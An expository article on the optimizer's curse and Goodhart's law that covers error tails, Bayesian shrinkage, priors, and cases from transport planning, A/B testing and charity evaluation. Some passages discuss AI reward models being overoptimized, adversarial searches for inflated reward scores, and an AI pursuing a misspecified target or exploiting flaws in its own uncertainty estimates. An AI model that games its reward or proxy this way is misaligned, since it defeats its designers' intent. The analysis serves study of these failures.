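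In another version of the simulation, every firm draws new luck in each round. The share of skilled firms then rises steadily even when luck has heavy tails, because a firm with one huge stroke of luck no longer keeps its advantage. Denrell and colleagues prove that this rise occurs for any continuous distribution of luck. For a planner, this means that rescoring the surviving plans can remove a blunder if the errors are independent each time, but not if the same model is reused.

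### Errors that depend on the plan

The theorems on light and heavy tails assume that errors are unrelated to true values. Kwa and colleagues give an example without this independence, in which selection fails even though errors are light-tailed and unbiased. True values follow a standard bell curve. Plans with true values between −1 and 1 get noisy estimates, and plans outside that range get perfect ones. Almost all the plans that clear a high enough bar are then mediocre ones with lucky errors. As the bar rises, their average true value approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because the better mediocre plans are more likely to clear it. The average stays bounded in either case, whereas a planner with independent bell-curve errors would keep finding better plans.

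El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but the tail is slightly heavier where the goal is lower. The power-law exponent of the error's density falls from 5 for the best plans toward 4 for the worst. That small difference is enough for the average goal of the selected plans to go to minus infinity. Checking the estimates for bias and typical error size at every level of quality would not reveal the problem.

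Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat dependence more systematically. When goal and error both follow bell curves and may be correlated, the average goal among proposals with measures above a high bar m is about

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) · m

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance. If the goal varies more than the error, the fraction is positive and selection keeps paying, whatever the correlation. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this *benign*, because the measure gets less and less informative among the top proposals while the goal keeps improving. If the error varies more than the goal and runs strongly against it, a + c can be negative, and stricter selection then makes things worse. But in that case the measure had a negative correlation with the goal from the start, so a look at a random sample of plans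 would reveal the problem.

In their heavy-tailed example, the goal can't fall below 0, and proposals with goal values near 0 tend to have the largest errors. As the selection threshold rises, the average goal value of the selected proposals falls to 0, the worst possible. This one example doesn't show that dependence between goal and error usually has such a bad effect, but the outcome is worse than in the independent case, where the selected plan ends up average.

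### What real errors look like

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in reward models, which are trained on human judgments to score a language model's answers. They scored 30,000 random strings of text fragments and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, then used an attack method to search for inputs with extreme scores. The scores of the chatbot's texts roughly followed a bell curve, and the attack raised the score from an average of 0.33 to only 2.24. They conclude that the errors are probably light-tailed, since a heavy-tailed error would normally make the scores heavy-tailed as well.

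But earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues had found that optimizing hard against small reward models does lower true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that texts with large errors also tend to be bad. Another possibility is that their samples were too small, since a large error that occurs once in a million texts would probably not appear among 30,000.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimization of a general-purpose AI system turns harmful, and that developers should therefore set a limit on optimization. The blunder example supports the premise, since the best number of plans depends on an error rate that ordinary checks miss. The conclusion needs more support, because the paper treats harmful errors as the plausible default, while the theorems show only what happens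 if errors have certain tails. A planner can also learn about its blunders by testing the plans it selects, since blunders are concentrated among them.

### From measures to forecasts

Most of these results concern a measure that stands in for a goal, such as citations for scientific merit. They also apply to a planner's forecasts, because the proofs use only the fact that selection is based on the sum of a true value and an error. A forecast of what a plan will achieve is such a sum, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang list "strategic plans" among the proposals their model covers. The theorems describe what happens as the threshold for selection rises. Comparing more plans has much the same effect, because the highest estimate keeps rising as the planner adds plans.

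The extremal variant also applies to planning. A planner's model usually comes from experience with ordinary plans, but the plan with the highest estimate is often unusual, and the model may be badly wrong about it. These errors depend on the plan, so the reassuring theorem for independent light-tailed errors doesn't cover them.

Manheim and Garrabrant's other two variants involve more than selection. In the *causal* variant, acting on the measure breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher changes students' grades and the grades stop reflecting what the students learned. In the *adversarial* variant, other people exploit the measure for their own ends. These problems arise only when the planner acts, or when someone who wants a plan chosen can influence the estimates.

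The analogy also fails because learning reduces errors of estimation but doesn't correct a misspecified target. Arbital distinguishes the AI's current estimate of its target, the target its designers formally specified, and what the designers value. As the AI learns more, its estimate converges on the formal target, but the gap between that target and what the designers value doesn't shrink, because the AI has no reason to treat it as an error. Better data and more computation can therefore improve a planner that forecasts the right quantity badly, but they make a planner that accurately forecasts the wrong quantity more effective at pursuing it.

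## How Bayesian shrinkage corrects the estimates

A planner can remove the average overstatement without collecting any new data, provided it knows roughly how good plans of this kind tend to be and how accurate its estimates are. Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior, which is what the decision maker believed about a plan's value before analyzing it. The procedure has four steps:

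1. State a prior for the plans' true values. If the prior is a bell curve, this means giving its mean, μ₀, and its spread, τ.
2. State how accurate each estimate is, by giving the typical size σ of its error.
3. For each plan, use Bayes' rule to compute the posterior mean, which is the plan's average true value given both the prior and the estimate.
4. Choose the plan with the highest posterior mean, and use that number as the forecast.

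When the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, step 3 comes down to one formula:

posterior mean = μ₀ + r(V − μ₀)

Here V is the estimate and r is the reliability, τ²/(τ²+σ²). The formula is the earlier result that a plan with estimate V is worth rV on average, when values are measured relative to the average plan.

Suppose factory sites are worth $40 million on average, with a spread of $10 million, and the estimates have errors of $10 million. The reliability is 1/2, so a site with an estimate of $60 million gets a forecast of $50 million. A perfect estimate would have a reliability of 1 and wouldn't shrink at all, while one that was almost pure noise would shrink nearly all the way to $40 million.

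When τ = σ = 1 and the average plan is worth 0, the formula reduces the average winning estimate among 1,000 plans from 4.58 to 2.29, which matches the average realized value. The outcome in any one case will usually still differ from the forecast, and the standard deviation of that difference is σ√r, or 0.71 here.

### Why selection no longer biases the forecast

An unbiased estimate averages out to the true value if analysts repeat the analysis many times for the same plan. A forecast instead requires the average true value of all the plans that could have produced the same estimate. Suppose again that τ = σ = 1 and the prior mean is 0, and that a plan's estimate is 2. The plan could be worth 3 with an error of −1, or 1 with an error of +1. Those two errors are equally likely, but plans worth 1 are about 55 times as common as plans worth 3. Across all plans with an estimate of 2, the average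 true value is 1.

The proof that this removes the curse is short. Let V now stand for the whole list of estimates, let M_i = E[μ_i | V] be the posterior mean of plan i, and let c be the plan with the highest posterior mean. The list V determines which plan is c, so conditioning on V treats c like any other plan:

E[μ_c | V] = M_c

Averaging over all the lists of estimates that could have come up gives

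E[M_c − μ_c] = 0

so the expected disappointment is zero. The argument doesn't work for the original estimates, because V_c is not the average true value of plan c given the estimates.

The proof's only assumption about how the planner chooses is that the choice depends on the estimates, so it also covers a planner that funds the top three plans or every plan above a threshold. The proof doesn't require normal distributions, which matter only for the simple formula.

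The statistician Philip Dawid wrote in 1994 that Bayesian posteriors "are already fully conditioned on the data," so the posterior for a quantity is the same whether the analyst picked it in advance or because of the data. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrates this with a simulation of drug screening. In each run, ten compounds had true activities with a variance of 1 and measurements with an error variance of 4, so the reliability was 1/5. Senn recorded one compound at random in 500 runs and the compound with the highest measurement in another 500. The compounds with the highest measurements also had higher true activity than the random ones, but the line relating true activity to measurement was almost the same in both groups, with a slope of 0.19 for the random compounds and 0.20 for the others.

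The correction doesn't depend on how many plans the planner compared. With a prior mean of 0 and a reliability of 1/2, an estimate of 3 shrinks to 1.5 whether it was the best of ten or the best of a million.

Many statisticians find this surprising, because frequentist methods hold the true values fixed and ask how a procedure performs over repeated samples, and by that standard selection does matter. Both views are right about different averages. The Bayesian guarantee averages over true values as well as errors. Suppose three plans all happen to be worth 0. Halving the highest estimate still leaves the forecast about 0.42 too high on average. If the plans happen to be worth −2, 0 and 2, halving makes the forecast about 0.8 too low. Over all the sets of true values that the prior allows, in the proportions that it gives them, these misses cancel. (If the prior is wrong, they need not.)

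### When shrinkage changes the choice

Shrinkage can change the decision, and not only the forecast, if some estimates are more reliable than others. The table compares two cases for three factory sites, one where every estimate has an error of about $10 million and one where the errors differ by site. Both cases use the same prior as before, with a mean of $40 million and a spread of $10 million. All figures in the table are in millions of dollars.

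| Site | Estimate | Forecast with equal errors of 10 | Unequal errors | Forecast with unequal errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 50 | 20 | 44 |
| B | 52 | 46 | 5 | 49.6 |
| C | 46 | 43 | 10 | 43 |

With equal errors, every estimate moves the same fraction of the way toward $40 million, so the ranking doesn't change. The company still picks site A, but expects $50 million from it instead of $60 million. With unequal errors, the estimate for site A has a reliability of 0.2, compared with 0.8 for site B, and site B has the higher corrected estimate.

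Shrinkage can also show that the company should build nothing. Suppose a factory would cost $51 million at any of the sites. By the original estimates, site A would make a profit of $9 million. After shrinkage, no site is worth $51 million at either reliability, so even the best site is expected to lose money. To justify building, an estimate would have to exceed $62 million with a reliability of 1/2, or $95 million with a reliability of 0.2. Shrinkage can turn an estimated profit into an expected loss only when the average site is worth less than the factory costs.

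Shrinkage can prevent bad choices by reordering the options. In Yudkowsky's example of ten options, five are worth 10 with errors of about 2, and five are worth −20 with errors of about 100. The ten true values have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15. Suppose the planner uses these as its prior and knows how noisy each estimate is, but not which options are good. A typical winning estimate of 99 from a bad option shrinks to −2.7, while an estimate of 12.3 from a good one shrinks only to 12.0. A bad option would need an estimate of nearly 770 to outrank that good one, which requires an error of almost eight standard deviations.

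*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post about Smith and Winkler's paper, proves that choosing by posterior mean never gives worse results on average than choosing by the original estimate. Let j be the plan with the highest original estimate. Then

E[μ_c] − E[μ_j] = E[M_c − M_j] ≥ 0

The equality holds because each plan's average true value, given the estimates, is its posterior mean. The inequality holds because c has the highest posterior mean by definition. If the two rules sometimes choose plans with different posterior means, choosing by posterior mean is strictly better.

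Correcting the forecast doesn't always improve the choice, however. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared several non-Bayesian corrections in simulated experiments with two treatments. They recommend choosing the treatment with the higher average result. To forecast how well it will do, they recommend using that uncorrected average only when the true difference between the treatments is large. When the treatments are similar, they recommend cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to choose the winner and another to estimate its value. This leaves less data for choosing.

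A correction can also lead to a bad decision when a company tests a new version of something against the one it already uses. Removing the bias usually makes the estimate more variable. Berman and colleagues warn that the company may then lose confidence that the new version is better and fail to adopt a real improvement.

### Where the prior comes from

Shrinkage requires a prior mean, a spread of true values and an error size, and analysts rarely know any of them exactly. They can draw on past estimates and their outcomes. A company can plot the outcomes of its past projects against the analysts' predictions and fit a line. The line gives the average outcome for each level of estimate, which is the corrected forecast.

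Companies usually know the outcomes only of projects they carried out, but Senn's simulation suggests that these projects are enough to find the right line, as long as the company selected them by their estimates. In the simulation, the line was the same for the chosen compounds as for the random ones. The line also corrects for steady exaggeration. If analysts always add $5 million, it shifts to offset the excess. The company can therefore make accurate forecasts without finding out whether biased analysts or selection caused the disappointment.

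If outcomes are unavailable, analysts can derive the prior from the estimates themselves, an approach called empirical Bayes. Suppose 1,000 estimates have a variance of 2, and the analysts know from repeating some of the analyses that the error variance is 1. The remaining variance of about 1 must come from the true values, so the reliability is about 1/2.

A famous result in statistics by James and Stein leads to nearly the same correction without assuming any prior. They considered several quantities, each with one unbiased estimate whose error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With three or more quantities, multiplying every estimate by

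1 − (p − 2)/S

gives a smaller total squared error on average than leaving the estimates alone, whatever the true values are. Here p is the number of quantities and S is the sum of the squared estimates. For the 1,000 plans S would be about 2,000, so the multiplier would be 0.501, almost exactly the reliability. Berger (2025) credits this result with giving hierarchical Bayes, a more flexible version of the same idea, considerable impetus without intending to.

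Empirical Bayes doesn't require true values to follow a bell curve. Bradley Efron's 2011 paper "Tweedie's formula and selection bias," which García Rasines, in *Selective Inference*, includes in a lecture on Bayesian methods and selection, concerns a formula that works for any distribution of true values, as long as the errors are bell-shaped:

posterior mean = V + σ² · (slope of ln f at V)

where f is the density of all the estimates, a smoothed histogram. Near the top of the range higher estimates get rarer, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the estimate. If the histogram is a bell curve, the result is the ordinary shrinkage formula. With few estimates the slope at the extreme top is hard to measure, and that is where the winning plan is.

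Hierarchical Bayes treats the prior mean as uncertain and uses all the estimates to learn about it. In Smith and Winkler's version, each estimate shrinks toward a weighted average of the general prior mean and the average of the current estimates. Gelman notes that the 2007 paper on decision trees also used hierarchical Bayes, along with a method that measures the bias by simulating new data from a fitted model.

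In a hierarchical model, the other plans affect the forecast for the winner. Senn considers a group of similar compounds in which the highest measurement is 3 and the others average 1. The error variance is 1/2, and before any testing a compound's activity has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Without the hierarchy, the forecast for the top compound is 2, whatever the other measurements are. With it, the forecast depends on how much of the prior variance comes from differences within groups rather than between them. The figures below apply Senn's formula to 100 compounds.

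| Share of the variance within the group | Forecast for the top compound |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.01 |
| 25% | 1.67 |
| 50% | 2.00 |
| 80% | 2.21 |

If compounds in a group hardly differ, a measurement of 3 among measurements averaging 1 is almost certainly an error. If they differ a lot, the other results raise the forecast because they show that the group as a whole is better than the prior mean of 0. In a second simulation with grouped compounds, Senn found that the line relating true activity to measurement differed between chosen and random compounds. A company whose projects come in groups like this can't rely on a single line fitted to its past winners and should also consider the estimates for the rival projects.

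### Cost overruns in transport projects

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that transport infrastructure projects tend to cost more and deliver smaller benefits than planners predicted. They attributed this to deliberate misrepresentation by the people promoting the projects. In 2009 Flyvbjerg argued that honest mistakes would have produced errors spread more evenly around zero.

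Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, show that this doesn't follow. Even if the errors average zero over all the projects planners consider, researchers see the final costs of only the ones governments selected. Eliasson and Fosgerau tested how large the effect of selection could be, using the 461 road and rail investments that competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the highest estimated benefit-cost ratios.

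In the simulation, with errors of about 30%, the selected projects cost on average about 15% more than estimated, and their estimated benefits were about 15% too high. With errors of 50%, both figures rose to about 30%. Stricter selection widened these gaps. When the simulation selected the top 10% from a list ten times as long, with errors of 40%, costs overran by almost 40%. A review of 21 studies of real projects found average cost overruns between 0% and 50%, so selection alone could plausibly produce overruns of this size.

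The simulation doesn't show that selection did produce them, because Eliasson and Fosgerau assumed the error sizes rather than measuring them. They also acknowledge substantial evidence of deliberate deception. Selection bias requires that the estimates influence which projects get built, and some studies have found that benefit–cost ratios had little or no effect on governments' choices. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that estimated costs almost always matter, because money is scarce, and that planners drop many ideas before anyone publishes an estimate. The simulation probably understates the bias in one respect, because the listed figures already contain errors that make the projects look more different from each other than they really are.

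Eliasson and Fosgerau also derive a prediction that researchers can check using only completed projects. If each estimate is the true value plus an error, selection makes the overstatement smaller for projects that turned out better, since a good project can be selected without a favorable error. This pattern would be evidence of selection, but exaggeration could also be present.

Several countries now add a standard percentage, called an uplift, to cost estimates. A uniform uplift makes the budget more accurate but doesn't change which projects a government chooses if it builds a fixed number of them. Different uplifts for different types of project can change the choice. Suppose past rail projects ran 40% over budget and road projects 10%. With matching uplifts, a rail project's estimated ratio of benefits to costs would fall from 1.5 to 1.07, below that of a road project whose ratio fell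 from 1.3 to 1.18. Uplifts are cruder than shrinkage because they treat all projects of one type alike, while shrinkage makes the largest deductions from the estimates furthest above the average.

Governments might instead respond to overruns by requiring a higher estimated benefit–cost ratio before approving a project. This raises the average quality of the approved projects, but it also increases how much their ratios are overstated on average. Flyvbjerg concluded that errors and biases this large make cost–benefit analysis strongly misleading. In the Swedish simulation, though, the selected projects had a much higher average benefit–cost ratio than randomly chosen ones, even when the errors were large.

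### Features launched after online experiments

Companies often evaluate new website features with A/B tests, in which a random group of users sees the feature and the company compares their behavior with everyone else's. The company launches the features that do well and may then add up their measured gains to see how much each team contributed. Because the company chose these features for their measured gains, the total is too high. *Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018) addressed how to estimate this bias. Shen also wrote a post about the problem at Airbnb, which launched features whose tests showed statistically significant success. When a reader asked Gelman about the post, he recommended fitting a multilevel (hierarchical) model in a reply titled *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*.

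Kessler (2024), in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, applied the shrinkage formula to Amazon's A/B tests from 2023. The prior used an estimated mean and spread of true effects, and each test had its own error size. For simplicity, Kessler assumed that Amazon launched every feature whose measured effect passed a standard threshold. This rule depends only on the estimates, so by the proof above it does not bias the posterior means. The table shows the results for three of the twelve product groups, with the uncorrected total for the company set to 1.

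| Product group | Total of measured effects | Total after shrinkage | Share before | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.006 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 7 | 0.073 | 0.042 | 7.3% | 10.2% |
| 12 | 0.324 | 0.130 | 32.4% | 31.5% |
| All twelve | 1.000 | 0.413 | 100% | 100% |

The corrected total is nearly 60% smaller than the original. The correction also changes how the groups compare, because the formula shrinks estimates from noisy tests more than those from precise ones. Group 3's share of the total falls by about half, while group 7's rises by about 40%. A company that divided its budget according to the uncorrected totals would reward some groups partly for having noisy tests.

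The figure of 0.413 is a model's estimate, since nobody at Amazon observed the true combined effect of the launches. Kessler checked the method on simulated tests, where the true effects were known, using error sizes from Amazon's records. The corrected totals were closer to the truth than the uncorrected ones in almost every case, except when the true effects varied more than twice as much as the prior assumed. The calculation assumes that features don't interact. If two features launched together partly duplicate each other, their combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, even when the forecast for each one is right.

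## What Bayesian shrinkage cannot correct

The proof that shrinkage removes the expected disappointment assumes that the planner's prior and its beliefs about the errors are correct. One step sets the chosen plan's average true value, given the estimates, equal to the posterior mean that the planner calculated. The posterior mean depends on the planner's beliefs, while the average true value depends on how good the plans really are and how large the errors really are. If those beliefs are wrong, the two can differ and the disappointment can return.

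The proof that Bayesian shrinkage brings average disappointment to zero assumes that plans really differ as widely as the prior supposes. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* uses this assumption to explain a puzzle. A planner with an extremely wide prior barely shrinks its estimates, so it behaves almost exactly like a planner that ignores the curse and is regularly disappointed, yet the proof gives it an average disappointment of zero. If the true spread of plans, τ, is 100 and the spread of errors, σ, is 1, errors hardly ever change which plan ranks first, and the best-looking of 1,000 plans falls only 0.03 short of its estimate on average. If τ is really 1, the planner with the wide prior forecasts 4.58 and gets 2.29, just as it would without any shrinkage.

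### A prior that is too wide

A much smaller mistake about τ is still harmful. Suppose τ, the standard deviation of the true values, is 1 and the errors also have a standard deviation of 1, but the planner believes τ is 2. It then calculates a reliability of 4/5 when the correct figure is 1/2.

| Plans compared | Forecast with the right prior | Forecast with the wide prior | Realized value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
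| 10 | 1.09 | 1.74 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 3.67 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 5.50 | 3.44 |

With 1,000 plans, the forecast is still 1.38 too high after shrinkage. Shrinkage removes 40% of the original overstatement in every row of the table, so the remaining overstatement grows with the number of plans. If the prior were correct, the number of plans would not affect the forecast's accuracy.

A prior that is too narrow produces the opposite mistake. A planner that believes the spread is 0.5 calculates a reliability of 1/5 and forecasts 0.92 for the best of 1,000 plans, which would actually yield 2.29. If each plan costs 1.5 to carry out, the planner will usually reject all of them and never learn that its forecast was too low.

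*Crossvalidation* predicts that priors will err on the wide side, because people express ignorance by spreading their beliefs out. But a planner can be ignorant of both how good plans of this kind are in general and how much they differ from each other. With many plans to compare, only the differences between plans should determine how much to shrink. Suppose the planner's variance of 4 is made up of 3 for the general level and 1 for differences between plans. A hierarchical model, which learns the general level from the estimates, then correctly forecasts about 2.29 for the best of 1,000. The forecast of 3.67 comes from assigning the whole variance of 4 to differences between plans.

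A planner can sometimes detect the mistake from its estimates. If it believes τ = 2 and σ = 1, it expects the estimates to have a variance of 5, and 1,000 estimates with a variance of 2 would clearly contradict that. But a planner that believes τ² = 1.6 and σ² = 0.4 expects a variance of exactly 2, so the estimates don't contradict its beliefs. Its reliability is again 4/5, and it makes the same forecast of 3.67. From the estimates alone, the planner can infer only the sum of τ² and σ². To divide the sum correctly, it has to repeat some of the analyses or look at outcomes. By repeating an analysis, it can detect only the errors that change between repetitions. If both versions rely on the same wrong figure, the resulting error looks like a real difference between plans.

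### An error model that is too tame

Mistakes about the shape of the error distribution can be much worse than mistakes about its spread. In the earlier example of rare blunders, one estimate in a thousand has an error with a standard deviation of 100 instead of 1. Suppose a planner knows the true spread of plans but assumes that all errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, so it halves every estimate. Among 10,000 plans, the highest estimate is almost always a blunder and averages about 150, which the planner shrinks to about 75. The best ordinary plan has an estimate of about 5.4, which shrinks to 2.7. The planner therefore picks the blunder, whose true value is about 0 on average.

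Shrinking the estimates more doesn't help, because multiplying them all by the same fraction never changes their order. If the planner used the actual standard deviation of all the errors, 3.3, it would multiply every estimate by 0.083. The blunder's forecast would fall to 12.5 and the ordinary plan's to 0.45, so the planner would still pick the blunder.

If a planner knows that one estimate in a thousand is a blunder, but not which ones, it can apply Bayes' rule with the correct error model. Its forecast then no longer rises steadily with the estimate.

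| Estimate | Forecast assuming bell-curve errors | Forecast allowing for blunders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.03 |
| 150 | 75 | 0.015 |

An ordinary plan would almost never have an estimate of 8, so an estimate that high is nearly certain to be a blunder. This planner prefers a plan with an estimate of 6 to one with an estimate of 150. When it chooses from 10,000 plans, the chosen plan has a realized value of about 2.6.

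The planner needs to allow for blunders, but the rate it assumes doesn't have to be accurate. An estimate becomes more likely than not to be a blunder at about 6.7 if the planner assumes a rate of one in a thousand, and at about 7.3 if it assumes one in ten thousand. If its error model rules out blunders, no estimate, however absurd, will lead it to suspect one.

### An error common to all plans

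Suppose a company's forecasts all assume too high an oil price, which adds 3 to the estimate of every plan. As before, τ and σ are 1, the average plan is really worth 0, and there are 1,000 plans. The error doesn't change the ranking, so the chosen plan is still worth 2.29 on average, but the planner's forecast of its value depends on what the planner thinks could have raised the estimates.

| What the planner believes | Forecast | Realized value |
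| --- | --- | --- |
| The average plan is worth 0, and plans share no error | 3.79 | 2.29 |
| The average plan's worth is unknown, and plans share no error | 5.29 | 2.29 |
| The average plan is worth 0, and plans may share an error | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Both are unknown, and equally uncertain | 3.79 | 2.29 |

The forecast of 5.29 comes from a planner that learns the prior mean from the estimates, a method that usually improves forecasts. The average estimate here is 3, so the planner concludes that the plans are unusually good. A planner that knows the average value of plans and allows for a shared error attributes the whole excess over that average to the error, and its forecast is right. A planner unsure of both the average value and the shared error can't tell whether the plans are good or the model overestimates them all, so it attributes part of the excess to each. Comparing more plans would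 not help it, because each new estimate contains the same error. It needs evidence from outside the model, such as the results of similar plans.

### Searching through flaws in the correction itself

To shrink its estimates, a planner must also estimate a prior and the size of each estimate's error. Yudkowsky argues in the Arbital article on Goodhart's curse that a search over a very wide space would find the flaws in both. Selecting for a high corrected value favors plans whose estimates should have been shrunk more, just as selecting for a high uncorrected estimate favors plans whose value was overestimated.

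Suppose the true values of 1,000 plans have a spread of 1 and every estimate has an error of 3, so the correct reliability is 0.1. The planner estimates the error size for each plan and, for ten of them, wrongly gets 1 instead of 3. It therefore uses a reliability of 0.5 for those ten, which makes their corrected values vary five times as much as the others'. One of the ten has the highest corrected value about 95% of the time.

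| How the planner treats the 1,000 estimates | Forecast | Realized value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| Correction with the right error sizes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correction with 1% of the error sizes too small | 2.4 | 0.5 |

The planner is effectively choosing among ten plans instead of a thousand. With 100,000 plans and the same 1% rate of mistakes, it forecasts 5.1 and gets 1.0. With the right error sizes, the forecast and the result would both have been 1.4. The wider search improves the chosen plan but also increases the amount by which the forecast overstates the result.

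Mistakes in the other direction matter less. If the planner thinks that 1% of the estimates are noisier than they are, it will overlook a few good plans, but it still has 990 others to choose from. So the argument holds even if the mistakes aren't optimistic on average, as long as some are and the search is wide enough to include them.

Arbital applies the same reasoning to the AI safety proposal that a system uncertain about what people value should avoid options where that uncertainty is high. The protection depends on the system's estimates of its own uncertainty, and a wide search would tend to select options where those estimates are too low. Yudkowsky admits that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions under which such selection does harm.

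### The dispute over whether usable priors exist

In all these examples a correct prior exists, but the planner doesn't have it. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, a 2019 essay by Chris Smith on Coverage Critic, argues that for many decisions nobody could get a correct prior. Smith (not the Smith of Smith and Winkler) had spent about two and a half years as an analyst at GiveWell, which recommends charities partly on estimates of how much good they do per dollar. For most of that time, Smith had led the work on GiveWell's main estimates.

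Chris Smith accepts that the Bayesian method may be excellent for an organization with plenty of past estimates and precisely measured outcomes. Charities rarely have such records. Most programs have never been rigorously evaluated, and some causes, such as preventing a pandemic that kills everyone, have no past cases to learn from. GiveWell's case for treating children for parasitic worms relied on follow-ups to a single study.

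The essay uses the writer David Chapman's term "wrong-way reduction" for a solution that replaces a hard problem with a harder one. Such a solution is typically a simple method that would supposedly settle every case if we had something we usually lack, which here is the prior. Some people fill the gap by treating all possibilities as equally likely, to which Chris Smith replies that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution." GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky suggested relying on an intuitive prior without a formal calculation. Smith finds this odd, because anyone who can describe a prior can calculate with it, and thinks the result is ordinary critical thinking under a mathematical name.

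Chris Smith calls numbers without solid grounds "hazy probabilities." One atheist might put the chance that an all-powerful god exists at 10%, another at 1% and another at 0.001%, and none could explain why they didn't pick a number several times larger. Shrinkage can be very sensitive to such differences. Suppose an estimate of 10 has an error of 2 and the average plan is worth 0. If the true values have a spread of 1, the forecast is 2. With a spread of 2 it is 5, and with a spread of 4 it is 8. People who can't say which spread is right can't use the formula to choose among these forecasts.

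Some readers replied that an imperfect correction is better than none. Using the raw estimate amounts to using an infinitely wide prior, which is usually the least plausible one. For forecasts, this reply is mostly right. If all the estimates are equally reliable and the prior mean is correct, shrinking with a wrong reliability r′ gives more accurate forecasts on average than not shrinking whenever r′ is above 2r − 1, where r is the true reliability. When r is 1/2, any partial shrinkage helps. When r is 0.9, shrinking with a reliability below 0.8 makes forecasts less accurate on average than not shrinking.

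An imperfect correction can improve forecasts but lead to worse choices. In the example of 1,000 plans, where the assumed error sizes were wrong for a few, the imperfect correction gave a much better forecast than no correction (2.4 instead of 10.3), but it halved the value of the chosen plan. A planner that doesn't know which estimates are more reliable can do worse by correcting them by different amounts than by leaving them alone.

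Another reply was that a charity evaluator only needs the ranking to decide where the next dollar goes, and if the curse inflates every estimate equally, the best-looking program is still the best choice. This is true when the estimates are equally noisy. Chris Smith answered that uncertainty differs between projects and that evaluators don't know how large it is. The ranking can then be badly wrong, as in Yudkowsky's example of ten options. The size of the forecast also matters to a donor deciding whether to give now or wait.

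One critic asked for advice that would apply to someone choosing the best-looking program but not to someone evaluating programs picked at random. If there were none, the worry about priors would be a general worry about uncertainty, unrelated to the curse. The planner with the wide prior makes forecast errors that average zero for a randomly chosen plan, because the mistaken prior raises the forecasts of good-looking plans and lowers those of bad-looking ones. For the best-looking of 1,000 plans, however, the errors average 1.38. Someone who selects therefore has a reason to spend more on finding out how reliable the estimates are.

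A further exchange concerned a planner that wants the coin that lands heads most often. It knows that one coin lands heads 90% of the time. It knows nothing about 9,999 others, which are all fair, so it treats every possible bias as equally likely and flips each of them ten times. A coin that lands heads all ten times gets a forecast of 11/12, or 92%, which beats the known coin. At least one fair coin will almost certainly do this, so the planner picks the known coin less often than it would by choosing at random. The planner follows the Bayesian procedure correctly and is still almost certain to be disappointed. One side regarded this as the optimizer's curse surviving a Bayesian correction. The other regarded it as ordinary ignorance, because the planner does not know that the other coins are fair. They disagreed mainly about what to call the problem.

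GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, by its researcher Adam Salisbury, explains that the organization instead adjusts individual inputs by judgment, without formal priors. The worm study found that treatment in childhood raised adult income by 10% a year. GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect, because nobody has replicated the result and it seems implausibly large given the treatment's small effects on outcomes such as years of schooling. It counts 74% of the measured effect for vitamin A supplements and barely adjusts the results of the seasonal malaria medicine trials. Multiplying by 0.13 is the same as shrinking toward zero with a reliability of 0.13, which would be right if the study's standard error were about 2.6 times the standard deviation of the true effects of such treatments.

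GiveWell prefers to adjust inputs because its staff have better intuitions about how much deworming could plausibly raise someone's income than about the cost-effectiveness of a whole program. It rejected a proposal by Noah Haber to rank programs by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of each estimate, because that would correct the same noise twice. Salisbury also describes a case where GiveWell had not been skeptical enough. Its estimates of how the value of bed nets differed between countries depended heavily on insecticide resistance data that were probably mostly noise. GiveWell doesn't know whether its adjustments bring the estimates closer to the truth, since it rarely observes the true values. Adjusting the inputs also can't fix a model that has the wrong structure.

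### The limits of computation

A planner with plenty of data and a sensible prior may still be unable to compute the Bayesian estimate. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) survey open problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about. They note that regressional Goodhart seems the easiest kind to beat, because a Bayesian estimate removes it. But this often fails in practice, because the estimate often takes too much computation and can be trusted only if the prior includes the true state of the world, a condition called realizability.

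In one example of the method at its best, a goal y follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and a measure x is always exactly 10 above or below y, with equal chances. The raw measure is nearly useless for picking a high y. But if x is 10.5, y must be 0.5 or 20.5, and 20.5 is essentially impossible, so the Bayesian estimate recovers y almost perfectly.

This depends on the planner knowing that the errors are exactly 10 in size. If they are 7, a plan with a y of 3 and a negative error has an x of −4, and the planner concludes that its y is 6. The planner still chooses fairly well, because it ranks all the plans with negative errors in the right order. Among 1,000 plans, it gets a y of about 3 on average but forecasts about 6.

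Computing an exact posterior mean takes more work the more ways a planner could be wrong. A model with 50 assumptions, each either right or wrong, has about 10¹⁵ possible combinations of mistakes, and the calculation has to weight each one by how well it explains the data. In practice planners have to approximate, and a search can select for errors in the approximate posterior.

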